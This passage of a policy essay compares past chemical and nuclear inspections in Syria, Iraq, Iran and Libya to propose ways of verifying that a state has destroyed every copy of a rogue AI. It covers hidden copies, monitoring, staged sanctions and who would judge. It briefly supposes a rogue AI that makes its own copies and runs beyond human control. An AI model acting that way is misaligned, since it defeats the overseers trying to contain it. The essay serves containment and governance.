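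The OPCW had already begun checking whether the declaration was complete. Its team found traces of nerve agents at a military research site that Syria had not declared, and Syria repeatedly amended its declaration as questions came up. By early 2025 the team had raised 26 issues and settled seven. The Associated Press's *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that Syria originally declared weapons at 26 locations and that the OPCW had reason to suspect about 100 more.

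Syria also moved evidence. Inspectors had examined two gas cylinders from a 2018 attack in the town of Douma and told Syria not to move them. In 2021 Syria reported that an Israeli airstrike had destroyed them at a site about 60 kilometres from where inspectors had last seen them. That year the OPCW's member states suspended some of Syria's rights under the treaty.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government has arranged 32 visits by inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to UN News' *Syria*. In May 2026 inspectors reached several high-priority undeclared sites and found dozens of bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type that struck Ghouta. Britain's delegate told the Security Council that the discovery was further proof that Assad had tried to deceive other governments. France's delegate thought the discovery was only beginning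 to reveal the hidden programme.

Syria's state news agency reported in September that the government was working with inspectors to destroy the undeclared weapons (Hammoud, 2026, *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*). The agency also reported that on 24 November the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, commended the government's cooperation (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

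Syria under Assad and Iraq under Saddam Hussein both revised their declarations under questioning, lacked documents and obstructed inspectors, but Syria still had chemical weapons and Iraq had almost none. Unanswered questions were therefore a poor guide to which state was hiding weapons. The sarin attacks in Syria after 2014 were much better evidence. With a rogue AI, the equivalent would be new activity that investigators could trace to a running copy. The absence of such activity would be weaker evidence, because a stored copy can sit unused.

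Because the OPCW had refused to close the Syrian file, when the new government opened the country, inspectors already had a list of places to visit and a record of which answers had made no sense. Even so, 17 months passed between Assad's fall and the discoveries of May 2026. An inspectorate for a rogue AI should keep a record of its unanswered questions, and of the people who might know the answers, for at least as long.

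### What Iran's inspectors lost

Inspectors measure uranium, seal its container and install a camera. If they return to find the seal intact and no gaps in the recording, they have continuity of knowledge and can vouch for the material without opening the container or weighing it again. According to Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?*, inspectors lose continuity of knowledge when an interruption lasts so long that they can no longer verify where material has moved, how Iran has stored it or what condition it is in.

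Iran had weakened the inspectors' record of its nuclear programme before anyone bombed its facilities. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and shut inspectors out of the workshops where it makes and tests centrifuges. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, later told its board that the agency's confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge "had been declining over time", according to Crisis Group. Inspectors still visited Iranian facilities almost every day until June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

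Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites there on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. In a June 2026 report, the IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% on the day of the first attack. The agency had verified 432.9 kilograms of this.

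The amount of uranium-235 in the stock, at 60% enrichment, was

440.9 × 0.6 ≈ 265 kilograms

Iran's highly enriched uranium amounted to between ten and eleven significant quantities, at the IAEA's threshold of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 each. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* also gives a figure of ten possible weapons if Iran enriched the material further. The 8 kilograms that inspectors had not verified contained less than 5 kilograms of uranium-235, so their account was nearly complete on the day they lost track of the uranium.

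Attempts to restore access have failed repeatedly. Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but UN sanctions returned later that month and Iran declared the agreement void in November. In February 2026 satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. In June Donald Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium on site, with IAEA supervision, as part of a final agreement. Three weeks later Trump declared the memorandum over, according to *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian outlet Tabnak's version of the IAEA's November report.

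In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025, and that inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day Israel attacked. The inspectors still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

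On 18 November Grossi said the agency could not say where Iran's material was or what had happened to it (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026)). He wants technical steps that would let inspectors return gradually, while Iran wants a wider political agreement first. Iran's deputy foreign minister has said inspectors will get no access until the war ends permanently and its conditions are met.

The IAEA has formally found that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material. This does not mean that Iran has diverted any. According to Dawn, the agency and Western governments believe that most of the highly enriched stock is intact. But governments can treat such a finding as an accusation. The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. The timing does not show that the finding caused the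 attack, but inspectors of a rogue AI should expect governments to use their wording for their own purposes. The terms of the inspection should state in advance the consequences of each possible finding.

Iran could still repair most of the damage to the record. If inspectors entered the tunnels and measured 440.9 kilograms of uranium at the right enrichment, they would know that nobody had taken it elsewhere. Finding a drive of AI weights intact after even one afternoon without monitoring would not give the same assurance, because someone could have copied it. Two separate cameras and guards from several countries would therefore be worth their cost, and governments should avoid threats that force inspectors to leave before they have erased the drives.

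### Closing the case but continuing to watch

Governments could accept the state's account, lift their sanctions and keep monitoring the state for years. The IAEA did something similar with Libya in 2008, when it closed the reported issues but kept looking for the missing plant designs as part of its routine work. An honest state would get what it was promised, and its officials would have a reason to keep cooperating. This approach also makes sense if the state has forgotten about some copies, because continued threats would do little to find them.

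Libya shows that closing a case too early can do little harm. *2011 Libyan Disclosures* puts the country's mustard agent at 24.7 tonnes before the new government's declaration and 26.3 tonnes after it, so Gaddafi's officials had left out about 1.6 tonnes, or 6% of the total. Inspectors found no sign that anyone had diverted the remaining declared stock during the war. Assad's hidden weapons were much more dangerous because his forces were willing to use sarin. An undeclared AI could be more like Assad's weapons, since one person could start it without anyone else's consent.

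Monitoring would have to cover the host state's processors and its data centres' connections to the outside world. Governments would find it hard to decide when to stop. Hardware becomes cheaper, so hiding a running copy would get easier each year. But defenders would have newer AI systems, and the rogue AI might lose much of its advantage over them. Governments could review the monitoring every two years by testing whether the rogue AI could still defeat current defences. For this they would need records of its abilities made before they destroyed the reference copy.

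### Relief in stages

Governments could lift sanctions in instalments, each tied to a task that inspectors can check. The host state might regain some of its blocked funds after it freezes its machines and inspectors watch it erase the declared copies. It could recover more after it produces records and witnesses, and the rest after a period of monitoring. At each stage, governments would need to know only that the state had finished the agreed task, not that every copy was gone.

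A state has reason not to hide a copy if the copy is worth less to it than the expected loss from being caught. If the copy is worth 10 units to the state and the chance of being caught is 10%, the state must stand to lose more than 100 units. Money that governments have already released no longer deters cheating unless they can take it back, so the incentive to comply weakens as the state collects its instalments. Trade permits and access to banks are easier to withdraw than cash is to recover. Permits to import AI chips should come last, because the chips could run a hidden copy.

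The Security Council controlled Iraq's income in this way under the oil-for-food programme. From 1995 it offered to let Iraq sell up to $1 billion of oil every 90 days, with the money going into a UN-controlled account. The Council wanted to feed civilians rather than reward disclosure, but the programme showed that governments can ease sanctions without giving up control of the money.

Governments took the idea further in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under its "snapback" rule, a party could complain of a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so one dissatisfied government could restore the sanctions. European governments used the rule in 2025, after Iran failed to resume full cooperation with the IAEA and clarify the status of its enriched uranium, according to Castanet's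 *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran responded by halting the Cairo agreement, under which inspectors had begun to return.

Reversible sanctions relief also makes the host state depend on the good faith of others. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. A host state could fairly ask that relief end only after specified events, such as a confirmed match with the rogue AI or a refusal of access lasting more than 24 hours. It could also ask that inspectors decide whether such an event has occurred, rather than the government that wants to restore sanctions.

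In most cases, staged sanctions relief followed by long monitoring is probably the best choice, because the state can receive some relief before anyone has determined whether hidden copies remain. It is weakest against a rogue AI that made its own copies, since unfreezing the state's accounts gives the AI no incentive to comply.

### Sanctions until the state proves it

Governments could keep every sanction until the state proves that no copy exists. This would preserve all their leverage and warn other states against harbouring an AI. Sanctions may also limit what a state can do with whatever it has kept. Sanctions on Iraq restricted its ability to buy weapons equipment, and a host state under sanctions would struggle to buy advanced processors.

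No state can prove that it has destroyed every copy, and Iraq shows what may happen when a government concludes that compliance will not help. In April 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, said that the United States opposed lifting sanctions automatically once Iraq had disarmed. The Arms Control Association judges that this removed Iraq's only incentive to cooperate. By June Iraqi officials were grabbing at the controls of the inspectors' helicopters in flight.

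In July 1998 the IAEA reported that it could not close Iraq's nuclear file, and the Security Council rejected a Russian proposal to end the nuclear investigation. Iraq suspended cooperation a week later. Iraq no longer had a nuclear programme, but the Council lost its inspectors because of remaining doubts, which further inspections might have reduced.

Sanctions make more sense against a state that is refusing a specific task, such as surrendering a particular drive or letting a particular administrator speak, because the state can end the sanctions by doing it.

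### Force

The threat of force helped persuade Syria to declare its chemical weapons in 2013, and the 1,300 tonnes that left the country could no longer kill anyone. Force can also stop a running copy of the AI if the host state refuses to switch it off, and that might be the strongest reason to consider force. An attack on a data centre would destroy its processors and any copies stored there.

A military strike would not reach a copy of the AI on a drive in someone's house, and it would probably destroy the logs that showed who had taken one. In Iran, the attacks badly damaged the enrichment plants, and Grossi said in October 2026 that he saw no sign that Iran had tried to rebuild them. But the attacks also ended the inspections that had kept track of the uranium. Damaging the plants limits the danger because Iran needs them to enrich more uranium, whereas a state can copy an AI's weights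 without any such plant.

### Rewarding late disclosure

A state that lied in its first declaration may later want to tell the truth. Iraq's cheater's dilemma was that each new admission made other governments less willing to lift the sanctions. Under staged relief, admitting to a hidden copy pays only if

cost of admitting + value of the copy < chance of being caught × loss if caught

Suppose again that the copy is worth 10 units and the state has a 10% chance of being caught, but that it would lose 150 units if caught. The right-hand side is 15, so the state has to lose less than 5 units by admitting to the copy. Iraq could lose about as much by making an admission as by being caught, because the sanctions continued either way.

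If late admissions carried no penalty, states could hold something back and reveal it later. A late admission should therefore leave a state slightly worse off than a full first declaration would, but much better off than discovery would. For example, the next instalment of relief might arrive three months late, but the state would keep everything it had already received. The terms should also specify what inspectors may do after an admission, so that one forgotten backup does not restart the whole investigation.

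Inspectors should give more credit to an admission that goes beyond what they already knew. Iraq's 1995 admission about biological agents was weak evidence of its honesty, because inspectors already had evidence of them. An official who reveals a drive that nobody suspected gives much better evidence of honesty, though a clever state might give up one copy to protect another.

Late disclosure is easiest for new governments. Libya's new authorities declared Gaddafi's hidden mustard agent within weeks of his death, and Syria's new rulers can blame Assad for everything inspectors find. Smaller changes of leadership could also make it easier for a host state to correct its declaration, so the agreement might give each new head of government, or each new minister responsible for the declaration, 90 days to do so without penalty.

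Individuals need a reason to talk as well. JNS's *Dozens more Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that Syria has arrested 18 people over the chemical weapons programme, including technical officials. The victims of the chemical attacks have a strong claim to justice, but some of these officials may know where the remaining weapons are, and fear of trial could keep others silent. Granting immunity to a technician who kept a copy of an AI would be easier to defend if nobody had used the copy.

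Rewards for informants can backfire when an interested government offers them. The US State Department has offered $20 million and possible relocation for information about Iran's nuclear work. The Business Times reports that Iran called the offer "appalling" and suggested that it could tempt IAEA inspectors to spy for Washington. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi had to assure Iran that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information. A neutral country should run any fund that pays informants about a rogue AI, and the fund should not pay inspectors or their families.

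### Whether Gaddafi's fall discourages disclosure

Libyan rebels killed Gaddafi in October 2011, nearly eight years after he agreed to disarm. NATO aircraft had supported them under a UN mandate to protect civilians. That March, North Korea's foreign ministry had already argued that Libya's disarmament was a way of preparing the country for attack, and North Korean officials have cited Gaddafi many times since. A government deciding whether to give up a powerful AI could also conclude that doing so would leave it open to attack.

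It is hard to tell how much Libya's example has changed what governments do. North Korea had tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, so it already had reasons to keep them. Assad agreed to give up chemical weapons less than two years after Gaddafi's death, and Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in 2015. But Assad kept some of his weapons and Iran kept its ability to enrich uranium, as one would expect if both governments wanted some insurance, though they might have wanted it without Libya's example. Libya was also years away from a working bomb in 2003, so keeping the programme might not have saved Gaddafi.

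The attacks on Iran may worry a host state more, because it would be giving inspectors a list of its data centres and the names of its best engineers. Iran accuses the IAEA of wanting to enter the damaged sites to assess how well American weapons worked. In the 1990s, allegations that the United States had used UNSCOM's inspections to collect intelligence led the Security Council to review its whole policy towards Iraq.

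The governments making the demand could promise not to attack declared sites while inspections continue, and not to use information from inspectors to choose targets. Nobody could credibly promise to protect the host state's government from its own people. Even the narrower promise might not hold in a crisis. The IAEA's member states resolved in 1985 and 1990 that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter, and those resolutions did not prevent the attacks on Iran. But if the agreement allowed the host state to suspend inspections without penalty after an attack, breaking the promise would have a clear consequence.

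### Who would judge

Inspectors usually establish the facts, and governments decide what to do about them. In Iraq's case the Security Council decided, and any permanent member could veto a resolution. When the Council voted in October 1997 on another demand that Iraq cooperate, five members abstained, including China, France and Russia. Days later Iraq ordered the American inspectors to leave.

The IAEA's board and the OPCW's member states can act against a state by majority vote, without a veto. But the IAEA's board has to turn to the Security Council for binding sanctions, where permanent members can veto them, and a vote does not persuade the losing side. After the discoveries in Syria, Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself".

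No international body has a mandate to judge whether a state has destroyed an AI. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the most powerful AI systems would probably need something like the IAEA, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would support such an agency. Researchers such as Harack and Krawec have since worked out some of the tools it could use. An agency designed to supervise developers would need separate powers to search a state's ministries and homes for a stolen copy of an AI.

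The most concrete official step so far came in September 2026, when Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a dialogue about advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House announcement, notes that the announcement left open which incidents would justify using the channel and what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent breaking into computers in either country. He thinks both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents.

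US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that talks between the US and China could cover responses to uncontrollable autonomous agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He also expects the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

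Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for coordination on safety, and Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. They expect to meet again in Miami in December.

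The incident channel could help one government tell another that a rogue AI has reached its territory, but it would not decide whether the other government had then destroyed every copy. If a case arose soon, governments would have to assemble a temporary panel, perhaps with technical staff from countries that had neither made the demand nor hosted the AI. The panel would publish its findings, and relief would continue on schedule unless an agreed majority of governments voted to stop it.

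That arrangement would be hardest to apply to the countries with the most processors. If the United States or China were the host state, it could veto any Security Council action, and few governments could afford to cut off trade with it for long.
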